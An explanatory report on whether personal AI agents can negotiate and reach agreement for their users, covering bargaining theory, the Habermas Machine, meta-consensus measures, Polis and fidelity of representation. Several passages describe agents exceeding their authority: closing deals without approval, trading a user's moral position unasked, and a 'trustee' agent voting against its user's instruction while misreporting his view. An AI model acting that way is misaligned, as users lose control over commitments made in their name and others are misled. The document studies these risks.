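# Personal AI agents that negotiate for people: can they find agreement?

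## What it means for a personal agent to negotiate for someone

A personal AI agent is an AI system that deals with others on behalf of one person, its user. Most such agents now run on a language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict how a piece of writing continues, which lets it hold a conversation or draft a proposal. The Straits Times article *How your AI agent may level the playing field against companies* describes one consumer version, Muse, a free app from Meta that negotiates deals and makes phone calls for its user. If two people each have an agent, the agents can talk to each other and look for terms that both users would accept. Researchers and companies have suggested using agents this way for matters as small as a second-hand bicycle and as large as national legislation.

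In an invented example, Marta and Tom are next-door neighbours in a block of flats. Marta wants to play the drums until midnight when friends come round, but the house rules set quiet hours from ten. Tom, who drives a delivery van and gets up at five on weekdays, has complained. They also share one parking space, which Marta usually takes because she gets home first, leaving Tom to circle the block. After two unfriendly notes under the door, each briefs an agent.

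The briefing starts with an interview. Marta's agent asks which nights matter most to her, how much she cares about the parking space and whether it should keep anything from Tom. She doesn't want him to know that she may move out in the spring. Tom tells his agent that Saturday noise hardly bothers him, and that he would rather Marta didn't know. Real interviews can be short. Before Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a trial in which the AI company's employees let agents buy and sell their belongings, each participant talked to the interviewing model for less than ten minutes.

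The agent uses the interview to write a profile, the stored description of the user from which it will work. On Habermolt, a public website where agents discuss political and other questions for their users, the profile is a free-text document. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent decides what is worth recording in this document and uses it in every discussion it joins. If Marta mentioned her neighbour's baby upstairs and her agent left it out of the profile, the agent won't consider the baby when it negotiates. And if Marta's agent asks about New Year's Eve, Tom's agent has to guess, because nobody asked Tom about it.

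Then the agents exchange messages. Tom's agent opens by asking for quiet from ten every night, as the rules provide, and Marta's asks that she be allowed to play until midnight on Fridays and Saturdays. After more messages, they propose that Marta may play until midnight on Saturdays only and that Tom gets the parking space from Sunday night to Thursday night.

Whether this is now an agreement depends on the last step, the user's approval, which existing systems handle very differently. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu and colleagues, 2026), people played live three-person bargaining games with an AI system as advisor, coach or delegate. The coach comments on an offer the player has drafted, and the player decides what to send, while the delegate acts in the player's place. Habermolt lets the agent act first and the user correct it later. In Project Deal, the agents closed deals without any sign-off,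 although Anthropic says in a footnote that it does not think agents should work this way in the real world. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025), which proposes giving every citizen an agent as political delegate, would let the owner decide how much freedom the agent has and when to step in.

According to Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, a French report that draws on the Financial Times, Anthropic is preparing negotiating standards for its agents and wants to settle when an agent must check with its user during a negotiation. One option it has studied is a signed document in which the user attests to the agent's task and the rules it must follow. French law has recognised the *mandat* since 1804, which gives one person the power to do something specific in another's name and nothing more. An AI agent is not a person, however, so it is unclear how far the concept applies to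 it. The distinction between predicting someone's choice and being authorised to make it matters in any legal system. Tom's agent may correctly predict that he would give up quiet Saturdays in return for the parking space, even though Tom never authorised it to offer them. Low and Duys (2026) concede in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, their plain-language account of building Habermolt, that working out a person's preferences does not give an agent that person's authority to act.

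### Mediators, personal agents and simulations

Discussions of AI and democracy often run together three quite different jobs that a language model can do.

Suppose the building's management collects both neighbours' complaints and has a single AI system draft a new house rule. That system is a mediator, which serves the whole group and represents no single member. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known example, the Habermas Machine, which turns people's written opinions and criticisms into statements of common ground. A mediator isn't there to win anything for Tom, or to keep Marta from learning that he is indifferent about Saturdays. Tom also has to take part himself. Low and colleagues point out that people in a mediated discussion must still read, write and come back as it develops, so human attention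 limits how many can join.

A personal agent is on Tom's side and can act for him while he is asleep. This makes it appealing but also causes most of its problems, because Tom cannot object to what the agent says if he does not know about it.

Now suppose the city council wants to know how residents would react to a stricter noise rule. It builds a model of Tom from his survey answers and asks the model questions. This is a simulation, which Tom did not ask for and will probably never hear of. Low and Duys name several start-ups that build such "digital twins" of individuals and whole populations to predict their behaviour. They object that even an accurate twin leaves the person no further say over how it represents them.

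A simulation of a person and a personal agent can use exactly the same technique, which is probably why people confuse them. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write what particular participants would have written about a draft statement. They call these models "digital representatives", but say they built them for simulation, to try out decision procedures before real people use them, and do not advocate them as substitutes for human accountability. A system is somebody's agent because that person gave it the job and can correct it or take the job away. Lavi makes a similar point by comparing the political delegate to a hired lawyer rather than a clone of oneself.

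One study can contain all three. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had an agent interview each human participant and then speak for that person in a discussion about an AI safety budget. A separate "policy writer" drafted the group's text and revised it during the discussion, as a mediator would. To develop the system, and to run thousands of discussions without humans, they used simulated personas with invented life stories. Results from those personas' agents are evidence about agents, but they provide little evidence about whether a real person would have felt well represented.

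### Trading wants and exchanging reasons

The two agents bargained over the drums and the parking space, meaning that each treated its user's wants as fixed and looked for a trade. To see why a trade was available, suppose a quiet Saturday evening is worth 5 euros to Tom, and playing until midnight is worth 30 to Marta. A week of weeknight parking is worth 20 to Tom and 5 to Marta. The house rules give Tom his quiet Saturday, and Marta has the parking space. If they swap, Tom is 15 euros better off (20 minus 5) and Marta is 25 better off (30 minus 5), without either of them changing what they want.

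This result depends heavily on what each person is entitled to at the start. If the house rules had allowed drumming until midnight, Marta would hold both the Saturday and the parking space, and Tom would have to offer something else, perhaps between 5 and 20 euros a week in cash. Marta would still drum and Tom would still get the space, but he would be paying for it. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay in favour of agent bargaining, Krier (2025) discusses whether people should begin with a right to make noise or a right to quiet. He grants that negotiation works either way and that the choice decides who ends up richer. It can also change which deal people reach, he adds, because what they offer depends on what they can afford. Even skilled agents cannot settle who should have had the right in the first place.

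Deliberation is an exchange of reasons among people who must decide something together, and it may change their views. Marta might learn that Tom gets up at five and conclude that she should not drum late on a weeknight, whatever he offers her. Tom might learn that she practises for paid work and stop thinking of the noise as mere thoughtlessness. In both cases, what they want changes without a trade. Anthis and colleagues trace the ideal to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that in deliberation the better argument should prevail over coercion and bargaining power. By that standard, Marta's parking space, which was her main asset in the bargain, should not affect when she may drum.

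Krier distinguishes negotiations in which willingness to pay decides the outcome from democratic ones in which every person has equal weight, and would have agents switch between them according to the issue. Equal weight gives people equal power, but they may still bargain rather than deliberate. For example, thirty households with one vote each can trade votes without anyone giving a reason for their position.

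The difference between bargaining and deliberation matters more for agents than for people. An agent can bargain from a profile while its user is away, because bargaining takes the user's wants as given. It is less obvious what is supposed to change in delegated deliberation, where personal agents take part without their users. Tom's agent may read a good argument for letting Marta practise and soften its position, but Tom hasn't read the argument and his view is the same as before. The agent can either keep to his view, in which case it is hardly deliberating, or adopt one he does not yet hold.

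### What agents might make cheaper, and what they leave open

Much of the interest in personal agents comes from the economic idea of transaction costs. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, describes these as the time, effort and resources that people spend on finding the right partners, negotiating terms with them and enforcing what they agree. Marta and Tom have no trouble finding each other. Negotiating is the hard part for them, mostly because it is embarrassing, and an agent could plausibly spare them that. Somebody would still have to enforce the agreement by knocking on the door if the drums were going at half past midnight. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, expect agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting but also to create new frictions, such as congestion and prices that are harder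 to read. They treat the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question.

Agreement among more than two people poses a further problem, even when agents make negotiating easy. Marta and Tom can require that both say yes, but a building needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many individual positions into one collective result. Suppose five households want quiet hours to begin at 9 p.m., 9 p.m., 11 p.m., midnight and 1 a.m. Quiet hours begin at 9 p.m. if the most common answer wins, at 11 p.m. if the middle answer wins, and at 10:48 p.m. if the answers are averaged. Even if every agent reports its user's wish perfectly, the result depends on which rule somebody chose beforehand.

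### From proposals to trials

Anthis and colleagues list proposals from 2005, 2007 and 2019 for software that would represent citizens in politics, under names such as "deliberationware" and "augmented democracy", and note that the technology was too limited for any major test. The recent work began with mediators at Google DeepMind. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model trained to write statements that people with differing opinions would approve. Another mediator, the Habermas Machine, followed in 2024 with 5,734 participants. Jarrett and colleagues presented DeepMind's first study of digital representatives at a workshop in 2023 and released it more widely in 2025. Outside the laboratories, a contributor to an online forum proposed in 2024 a congress of personal agents, one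 for each member of a constituency, which would debate at great speed and give their best compromises to the constituents for a vote. Someone replied that the best forms of democracy also involve learning more and perhaps changing one's mind. In a 2025 essay, Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, imagined agents striking deals over noise, traffic and new buildings among people who could never have negotiated in person.

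Results from trials with real users followed in 2026. Anthropic reported in April that agents for 69 employees had struck 186 deals in one week of December 2025. In September, according to Clubic, it published a second experiment, in which 201 employees swapped books through agents. Habermolt had accumulated 140 deliberations and 159 agents by the time Low and colleagues' paper came out in May. Anthis and colleagues ran the largest of these trials, with 746 people. Participants preferred having an agent speak for them to giving their input to a single AI system, but most would rather have taken part themselves.

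Marta and Tom can at least read what their agents propose and say whether it is what they wanted. A resident whose agent has joined forty discussions this month probably will not read them all, and the results may bind neighbours who had no agent taking part. Can personal agents find agreement that their users would recognise as their own? If so, would that be good for democracy?

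## What counts as agreement

An agent told to find agreement could return with any of four things. The first is a bargain, a set of terms that each side prefers to having no deal. The second is a consensus statement, a text offered as the shared position of a group. The third is meta-consensus, a shared understanding of how reasons bear on the options, which users can reach while still wanting different outcomes. The fourth is a map of where people agree and where they differ, which doesn't resolve the differences by itself. Reaching one of these doesn't guarantee another. For example, two neighbours can keep to a bargain for years while each thinks the other's reasons are nonsense.

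### Bargains

A party's reservation value is the worst terms it would accept rather than walk away. Suppose the seller of a second-hand bicycle would rather keep it than take less than 60 euros, and the buyer would rather keep taking the bus than pay more than 90. Any price between 60 and 90 leaves both better off than no sale. If the buyer's limit were 50, no price would be acceptable to both, however skilled their agents were. Reservation values depend on people's alternatives. If a friend offers the buyer a similar bicycle for 70, she will no longer pay 90 for this one.

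In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to pick one deal from the range. Nash's bargaining solution is the deal that gives the largest product when the two parties' gains, compared with walking away, are multiplied. At a price of 65 euros the seller gains 5 and the buyer 25, so the product is 125. At 75 euros each gains 15, and the product is 225, the highest at any price.

The method does more when there are two things to settle. Ana and Ben, another invented pair of neighbours, have no house rules to start from, unlike Marta and Tom. Ben plays records in the evening until Ana bangs on the wall, and they squabble over a parking space that belongs to neither of them. Each divides ten points between the two disputes according to how much they care about getting their way. Ana gives 8 to quiet evenings and 2 to the parking space. Ben gives 3 to the evenings and 7 to the space. Both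 count the present squabbling as 0.

| Deal | Ana | Ben | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| They alternate evenings and alternate weeks in the space | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Ana gets quiet evenings, Ben gets the space | 8 | 7 | 56 |

Ana and Ben both do better with a trade like Marta and Tom's than by splitting each issue down the middle. The even split gives each of them 5 (half of 8 plus half of 2 for Ana, half of 3 plus half of 7 for Ben), while the trade gives Ana 8 and Ben 7. The even split looks fair, and both would accept it if the only alternative were more squabbling. The trade is also Nash's solution, since no other way of dividing the evenings and the space raises the product of their totals above 56.

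Nash showed that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions. No other deal may be better for both parties than the chosen one. Parties in identical positions must gain equally. Removing deals that were not chosen must not change the choice. The result must not depend on the units each party uses to measure what they want. This last condition is useful for agents, because nobody knows how one of Ana's points compares with one of Ben's. Suppose Ana's agent scored her wishes out of a hundred, as 80 and 20. A rule that added up everyone's points would now give her both the quiet and the parking space, for a total of 100 against 87 for the trade. Under Nash's rule that outcome scores zero, because Ben gains nothing, so the rule still picks the trade.

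The rule favours whoever can more easily walk away. Suppose Ana could move into her sister's quiet flat, which she would rate at 7. The trade is now only 1 point better for her than leaving, and the largest product comes from a deal that gives her quiet evenings and the parking space one week in four. She ends up with 8.5 and Ben with 5.25. Ana gets a share of the parking because she could move to her sister's flat, even though that has no bearing on who ought to have the space.

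These calculations assume that both agents know all the numbers, which real negotiators usually hide. Even with perfect information, Ana and Ben have agreed to a deal without agreeing on a reason for it. Ben may still think Ana is oversensitive, and Ana may still think Ben is rude. If Ben sells his car next year, he will no longer need the space and will have no reason of his own to keep the music down.

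### Consensus statements and the Habermas Machine

A consensus statement is supposed to put a shared view into words. The Habermas Machine, Google DeepMind's mediator, writes such statements without the participants talking to each other. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* reports a trial of the system in which small groups, usually of five, spent about fifteen minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

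Each person first spends five minutes privately writing down an opinion, usually with reasons. The system then drafts perhaps 32 candidate statements, and a second language model predicts from each person's opinion how they would rank the drafts. The system combines these predicted rankings like ballots in a ranked-choice election, weighting everyone equally and using a counting rule that prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. The participants then rank the top drafts themselves and write private critiques of the winner. From the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner, the system drafts revised statements in the same way. The participants rank these too, then choose between the first winner and the winning revision.

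The simulated election contributed more to people's endorsement of the statements than any other part of the system, according to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), which several of the machine's developers wrote. The critiques also helped. In three cohorts, participants preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. In another experiment, groups ranked revisions that used the critiques higher than revisions that ignored them, so people weren't just favouring whatever they had seen last.

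The trial ran several experiments, all with British residents. For the comparison with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to mediate. These mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. This is a clear but modest advantage, and the humans were amateurs. In this comparison, neither the humans nor the machine could revise their statements in response to critiques. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, which raised their ratings somewhat, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in whether they summarised the opinions fairly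 or included the minority's view.

People's own positions also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement in a group as the difference between the shares on each side of a question, so a group divided 80 to 20 scores 60 percentage points. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average, and in one cohort the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups tended to shift towards the side that was already larger, although the revised statements gave the minority somewhat more weight than its share of the group. In another 75 groups, people read and rated one another's opinions but saw no group statement, and their agreement did not change. Something about the mediated process therefore brought people together, but not necessarily the AI, since an exploratory analysis found similar movement in the rounds that the human mediators won.

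Flechtner (2026) argues in *The Deliberative Deficit* that the trial cannot tell us whether people reasoned their way to agreement or the machine found words they could all put up with. A system that is good at finding acceptable wording will get high ratings whether or not anyone has thought through what divides the group. Palomo Hernández (2025) makes a similar objection in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, arguing that the design values agreement too highly and reduces people to producing and rating opinions in private.

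The trial gives both sides some support. Positions changed, which is stronger evidence of agreement than high ratings, and the groups that only read one another's opinions show that exposure alone was not enough to change them. But participants said their view had not changed in 60.3% of rounds, and in 66.6% they said the final group statement expressed what they now thought better than their own original opinion did. The same person must therefore have given both answers in at least a quarter of rounds. Perhaps the machine had put that person's view better than they had, or perhaps the statement was general enough to fit many views. A seven-point agreement scale can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't record how people reached their final positions.

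Tessler and colleagues set a lower bar for a statement than critics do. They use "common ground" to mean propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing them deeply. A statement of the form "we agree on X but disagree on Y" would count, and could set the agenda for a later vote or negotiation. They want the texts to serve as proposals that people can reject, and they concede that a process may not build trust or empathy if participants never meet. They also point to surveys in which participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints. On this account, a statement hasn't failed if people approve of it without fully agreeing, but an organiser who announces "the group's position" based on a high approval rating is claiming more than the approval shows.

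### Meta-consensus and how to measure it

Flechtner would rather test for meta-consensus, an idea from the political scientists Simon Niemeyer and John Dryzek. People reach it when they share an understanding of why they disagree, even if they still disagree sharply about what to do. (Tessler and colleagues instead use the word to mean accepting an outcome because the process was fair.) Meta-consensus is usually measured with the Deliberative Reason Index. Participants rate a list of considerations, typically 20 to 40 statements about the topic, and rank a shorter list of policies. The index measures whether people who think alike about the considerations also rank the policies alike, and whether people who think differently rank them differently to the same degree.

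In the version that Flechtner gives, the formula is

$$\text{DRI} = 1 - \frac{2}{n_p}\sum_{(i,j)} \left|\,\rho(C_i, C_j) - \rho(P_i, P_j)\,\right|$$

Here $C_i$ is person $i$'s ratings of the considerations, and $P_i$ is that person's ranking of the policies. The symbol $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two people put a list in the same order and −1 when they put it in opposite orders. The sum runs over every pair of people in the group, and $n_p$ is the number of pairs.

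Suppose Ana and Ben's building is choosing a rule about noise. Each of them rates the importance of five considerations and ranks four possible rules. To simplify the arithmetic, the table shows their ratings as ranks, with 1 as the most important.

| | Ana | Ben | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Considerations** | | | |
| Early risers need their sleep | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| The same rule should bind everyone | 2 | 5 | 9 |
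| Small children live here | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Neighbours should sort things out themselves | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| People should be free to enjoy music at home | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| **Possible rules** | | | |
| Quiet from nine | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Quiet from eleven | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| A music room in the cellar | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| No rule | 4 | 2 | 4 |

For a list of $n$ items without ties, Spearman's correlation is 1 minus six times the sum of the squared differences, divided by $n(n^2-1)$. The squared differences for the considerations add up to 38, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 38)/120, or −0.9. For the rules they add up to 18, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 18)/60, or −0.8. The gap between the two correlations is 0.1, and with only one pair the index is 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. Ana and Ben disagree about nearly everything, but they score close to the maximum of 1 because they disagree about the rules about as much as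 one would expect from their differences over the considerations.

Now suppose that Ben copies Ana's ranking of the rules, while his view of the considerations stays the same. They now agree completely on what to do, so the correlation for the rules becomes 1. The gap becomes 1.9 and the index falls to −2.8, although a mediator that looked only for approval would count this as a success. (Flechtner puts the bottom of the scale at −1, but the formula as printed goes lower whenever the average gap is greater than 1.)

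The index can give high scores to random answers, which matters for anyone who wants to use it on agents. If two people tick boxes at random, their correlations might be 0.05 for the considerations and −0.05 for the rules. The gap is again 0.1 and the score is again 0.8. In *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index*, Veri (2026) ran simulations on a variant of the index that compares two halves of a group instead of pairs of people. Random answers scored about 0.39 on average in groups of 30 and 0.68 in groups of 100. By comparison, a real group of 16 people in the Swiss city of Winterthur went from 0.22 before deliberating to 0.54 afterwards. Veri proposes a correction, but as printed it shrinks the gaps between weak correlations, which would raise the scores of random answers further.

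A single score is therefore hard to interpret. A rise between two surveys of the same people is more informative, especially if the correlations themselves are far from zero. One can check this on a scatter plot like the one *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) describes, where each point is a pair of people and the axes show their agreement on considerations and on preferences. Consistent pairs lie near the diagonal. If most points cluster around the middle of the plot, the people may just have answered carelessly. Groups of language models have taken the same survey, and their results are discussed later in this report.

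### Maps of agreement: Polis

A still less demanding approach is to find out who agrees with what. The best-known tool for this is Polis, open-source software from the American Computational Democracy Project that dates from 2014. Taiwan's government has used it often. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) describes how it works. Participants submit comments of at most 140 characters on a topic the organisers set. Others can agree, disagree or pass, but they can't reply. The software puts the votes into a table with a row for each person and a column for each comment. It then uses standard statistical methods to place people who vote alike near each other on a chart and to sort them into opinion groups. It labels the comments with the most "agree" votes in each group "consensus comments".

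Connor, a linguistic anthropologist, objects to the label because the software finds a pattern in votes without regard to what the comments mean. She calls the result an illusion of consensus. She quotes Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small Dutch city and gave up on Polis after one experiment. His association saw no connection in substance between the comments the software had labeled as consensus.

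This could happen in Ana and Ben's building. Nearly everybody might agree with both "we should build a music room in the cellar" and "the service charge must not go up". Both comments would appear as points of consensus, but the residents still wouldn't know how to pay for the room. Someone would have to notice the conflict and ask people which they would give up. Connor's criticism seems right about the word "consensus". It is a weaker objection to using the map as a record of where the opinion groups differ, since a residents' meeting could use that record to decide what to discuss.

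A map is also the least demanding of the four results for a personal agent. To contribute to one, Ana's agent only needs information about whether she agrees with a sentence, and not about what she would give up or when she would walk away, which it would need to bargain for her.

### Abortion law as a hard case

Agreement is often harder to reach than it is in disputes over noise and parking. For example, the agents' users might disagree about when, if ever, the law should permit abortion. One believes that abortion kills a human being, and the other believes that a ban forces women to carry pregnancies against their will.

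Nash's method starts from numbers for how much each party gains, and here the first user may refuse to give any. If no concession on another subject could make her accept legal abortion, there is no range of acceptable deals, and her agent ought to report that. The danger is that her agent estimates the numbers anyway. It might learn from her interview that she also cares a great deal about childcare, and offer the other agent her support for a more permissive abortion law in return for more nurseries. She would probably be appalled, because to her the life of a third party is at stake and isn't hers to trade. The other user could say much the same about other women's bodies.

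Legislatures do compromise over abortion, but usually by splitting the difference on abortion itself rather than trading it against another issue. Germany's 1995 law, for example, kept abortion unlawful in principle but exempted it from punishment in the first twelve weeks if the woman had received counselling. Ana and Ben did better by trading one issue for another than they would have by splitting the difference. But on abortion, most people would find a split easier to defend than a trade, because each side can point to something in the law that addresses its concern.

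A shared text is easy to produce and may have little substance. Both users could approve a statement that women facing an unwanted pregnancy deserve compassion and practical help without getting any closer to agreeing on abortion law. A text can also sound neutral but take a side. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025), a review of projects that OpenAI funded to gather public input on AI, quotes a participant's advice to someone weighing abortion, adoption and keeping the pregnancy. The participant tells her to find support from people who won't push her towards any of these options. Many opponents of abortion would welcome the kindness of this advice, but it treats the decision as the woman's own, which they dispute.

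Meta-consensus sounds more promising, since neither user has to give way. They might come to see that they both care about women's health and about protecting human life, and that they disagree about the moral status of the foetus. However, the index could easily mislead here. If the members of two hostile camps all give their own side's standard answers, both correlations are 1 within each camp and −1 between the camps. Every gap is then zero and the index is a perfect 1, although the camps may never have spoken to each other. On a question where people arrive with ready-made packages of reasons and conclusions, a high score is weak evidence of mutual understanding.

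The last of the four, the map, may well be the most useful. People could vote on dozens of narrower statements, about danger to the woman's life, time limits, free contraception or doctors who refuse to take part. The map might show that the two camps disagree on fewer of these than they thought, or that a sizeable group belongs to neither camp and cares mainly about the time limit. A statement in the "we agree on X but disagree on Y" form could report the same findings in prose. Nobody would have to pretend to share a view, and a parliament or a referendum would still have to decide the law. But if personal agents cast the votes, each would have to predict correctly how its user would respond to statements the user has never seen.

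## How faithfully an agent can represent one person

Tom's agent had to guess what he would say about New Year's Eve. An agent's fidelity is how closely what it says and obtains matches what its user would have said and obtained. Measuring fidelity first requires deciding whether the agent should aim for what Tom would say if someone rang him now or what he would want after thinking it over. Political theorists have long argued about the same choice for elected representatives.

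### Delegates and trustees

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* distinguishes delegates, who simply follow their constituents' expressed preferences, from trustees, who act on their own understanding of what is best. James Madison is a leading defender of the delegate view. The best-known trustee is Edmund Burke, who told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that "your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment".

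Suppose the residents of Tom's building vote on insulating the roof, which would raise everyone's service charge. Tom has told his agent that he opposes any increase. As a delegate, the agent votes no and gives his reason. As a trustee, it might calculate that his heating bill would eventually fall by more than the charge rises, vote yes, and tell the meeting that Tom is in favour. Tom may be glad of that vote in five years, but he may also be behind on his rent this month, which he didn't mention in the interview.

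Burke's version doesn't fully apply to personal agents. He wanted members of Parliament to serve the interest of the whole nation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as rejecting the idea that each should act as an advocate for his own side. An AI system that served the whole group in this way would be closer to a mediator. A personal agent can be a trustee only in a narrower sense, by using its judgement on behalf of one user. Lavi calls the citizen's agent a "delegate" and has it vote according to its owner's preferences, but also wants it to contribute expert knowledge, as a lawyer would. These two demands conflict whenever the agent's expert judgement goes against its owner's preferences.

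Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two roles using the same voters. They had a language model invent 100 Americans with detailed biographies, then asked four models how each person would vote on a list of policies. This was the delegate condition. In one version of the trustee condition, the model instead scored from 0 to 100 how well the person would fare after a "yes" and after a "no", in each of six five-year periods. The researchers added up the scores with the formula

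$$U(\alpha) = \sum_{t=0}^{5} \alpha^t u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the score for period $t$ and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the future. The agent votes for whichever answer has the higher total. If insulating the roof scores 30 for Tom in the first five years and 60 in every later period, and leaving it alone scores 50 throughout, the agent votes no when $\alpha$ is 0 and yes when it is 1. The vote changes at about 0.7. Somebody has to choose $\alpha$, and the scores are the model's own estimates of what is good for Tom.

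Those estimates mattered most for Republican voters, whose trustees often took liberal positions. Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its view without describing any voter. These answers, the model defaults, leaned liberal on contested questions such as immigration and the minimum wage. When the models acted as delegates for Republicans, only 19% of their votes on these questions matched the default. When they acted as trustees and gave the long term a heavy weight, nearly 62% did. For Democrats, the figure fell slightly, from 92% to 86%.

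Fulay and colleagues see a benefit on questions where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and the safety of genetically modified food. On these questions the trustees moved towards the expert view, and among Republican profiles agreement with it rose from 68% to 87%. But every model's default already matched the expert view, so the trustees may have moved towards the default in both cases, and here the default happened to be well founded. We can't tell from the experiment whether a trustee would follow the experts if its default were wrong, or whether the voters would have welcomed its judgement, since the voters aren't real people.

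A personal agent can get some of the benefit by telling Tom privately that the insulation would probably pay for itself, then voting as he instructs. This only works if Tom is available and willing to think about roof insulation. Even the strictest delegate has to predict what he would say on a question he has never considered.

### Different words, same outcome

Jarrett and colleagues argue that a representative need not reproduce a person's words, as long as the decision procedure leads to an equivalent outcome. For example, Tom might have written "some of us get up at five, you know", where his agent writes "Tom starts work early". The difference is harmless if the mediator drafts the same house rule either way, so requiring identical wording is too strict. Comparing the wording one message at a time can also miss small errors that may grow over several rounds of discussion.

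They define three classes of acceptable stand-ins, each containing the one before it:

- Clones would say each possible thing with the same probability as the people they replace, in every situation.
- Step-by-step equivalents may say something different, but after any single step the discussion is in an equally good state for everyone, by every measure of "good" under consideration.
- Outcome equivalents may differ along the way too, provided that each participant can expect the same payoff at the end.

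If the stand-ins have to work under every conceivable procedure, only clones pass the step-by-step test, because one can always conceive of a procedure that responds to a single misplaced comma. The outcome test can still leave room for harmless differences. Jarrett and colleagues adopt it and measure how far a set of stand-ins falls short:

$$\text{Representativity}(\pi^*, \tilde{\pi}) = \max_{\tau,\,Q}\; \mathcal{L}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim f(\pi^*,\tau)}\,Q(\omega),\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim f(\tilde{\pi},\tau)}\,Q(\omega)\Big)$$

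Here $\pi^*$ is how the real people behave, and $\tilde{\pi}$ is how the group behaves once agents replace some or all of them. The procedure $\tau$ turns behaviour into an outcome $\omega$, and $Q$ gives each participant's payoff from that outcome. $\mathcal{L}$ measures the gap between people's expected payoffs with and without the agents. The maximum selects the procedure and payoffs with the widest gap among those under consideration. Despite the name, a lower score is better, and a perfect representative scores 0.

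To see whether a language model could meet this standard, the researchers used records of British people working in groups of three to five with an early version of the Habermas Machine. The records covered 1,662 rounds of opinions and critiques from 2,290 people. The researchers trained two models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, to write the critiques, then tested the models on 462 people and on questions that had not appeared in training.

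In one example, a participant accepted a wealth tax but worried that the rich would leave if it were too severe. The trained 30-billion-parameter model generated a response that expressed agreement but added that the tax "should not be so severe as to make people leave the country". The trained 1-billion-parameter model's response was that the draft captured the nuances of the issue well. Before training, the smaller model had produced a paragraph about the government raising £45 billion.

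The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the person's real critique, and had a much larger language model compare the imitation with the original. They also fed the imitations to the mediator and used a separate model to predict how strongly each participant would agree with its revised statement. Critiques from the untrained models led to statements with clearly lower predicted agreement, while those from the trained models caused little or no drop. Larger models also did better. The models imitated people best when given their opinions and critiques on other questions, and much worse when given only their demographic details.

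These results come from an easy version of the task. The models had the person's written opinion on the question under discussion and only had to work out how that person would react to a draft. Tom's agent often won't have that much information. Also, no participant saw the imitation and judged whether it was fair. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge this gap and regard human endorsement as the most solid test of a representative.

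### The same test in a group of a thousand

Under this definition, a poor agent could look almost as good as a careful one because the mediator ignores its critique. This problem already appears in groups of five. When the researchers replaced just one person's critique, the larger judging model rated the resulting statements about equally good whichever model had written the critique. Even the untrained small model came within 13% of the ceiling, but it fell 30% short when they replaced everyone's critiques. The researchers attribute this to the mediator's tendency to disregard outlying critiques.

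Suppose a thousand residents of a housing estate vote 600 to 400 for quiet hours from ten. Tom votes in favour. If his agent had voted against, the result would have been 599 to 401 and the rule would still have passed. By the outcome test, that agent would represent him perfectly. Even if 99 agents had turned their users' "yes" into "no", the rule would have been the same. Averaging ratings has much the same effect. If residents rate a proposal from 0 to 10, an agent that reports 0 for someone who would have said 10 lowers the average by a hundredth of a point.

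Replacing everyone with agents at once, as Jarrett and colleagues also did, catches some of these failures, especially when the agents all err in the same direction, but it misses errors that cancel out. If Tom's agent and Marta's agent swapped their users' votes, each would argue for the other user's side, yet any procedure that counts votes regardless of who cast them would produce the same result.

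The formula allows a stricter test because it measures the largest gap across a set of procedures. If the set includes a procedure in which Tom alone decides, an agent that reverses his vote fails, while one that merely phrases things differently still passes. But a developer has to include that procedure, since testing agents only with the vote that the estate really uses won't reveal the problem. It would be sensible to test every user's agent as if that user alone decided.

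People sometimes want to object even when they know they will lose. A judge writes a dissent, and a resident asks for her "no" to go in the minutes. If the resident's agent stays silent, the group adopts the same rule, but she doesn't get the objection she wanted on record. If the participants are exchanging reasons, others can lose too, because someone might have taken up her argument later.

### How well models predict individuals

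Whichever test is used, the agent has to know its user. Studies that report high accuracy often measure something else, such as how well a model reproduces the answers of a whole group. Suppose 600 of the estate's 1,000 residents would answer "yes". A model that assigned "yes" to 600 residents at random and "no" to the rest would get the total exactly right, but on average it would be right about only 52% of individuals (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that answered "yes" for everybody would be right about 60% of individuals, but would wrongly predict that the residents all agree.

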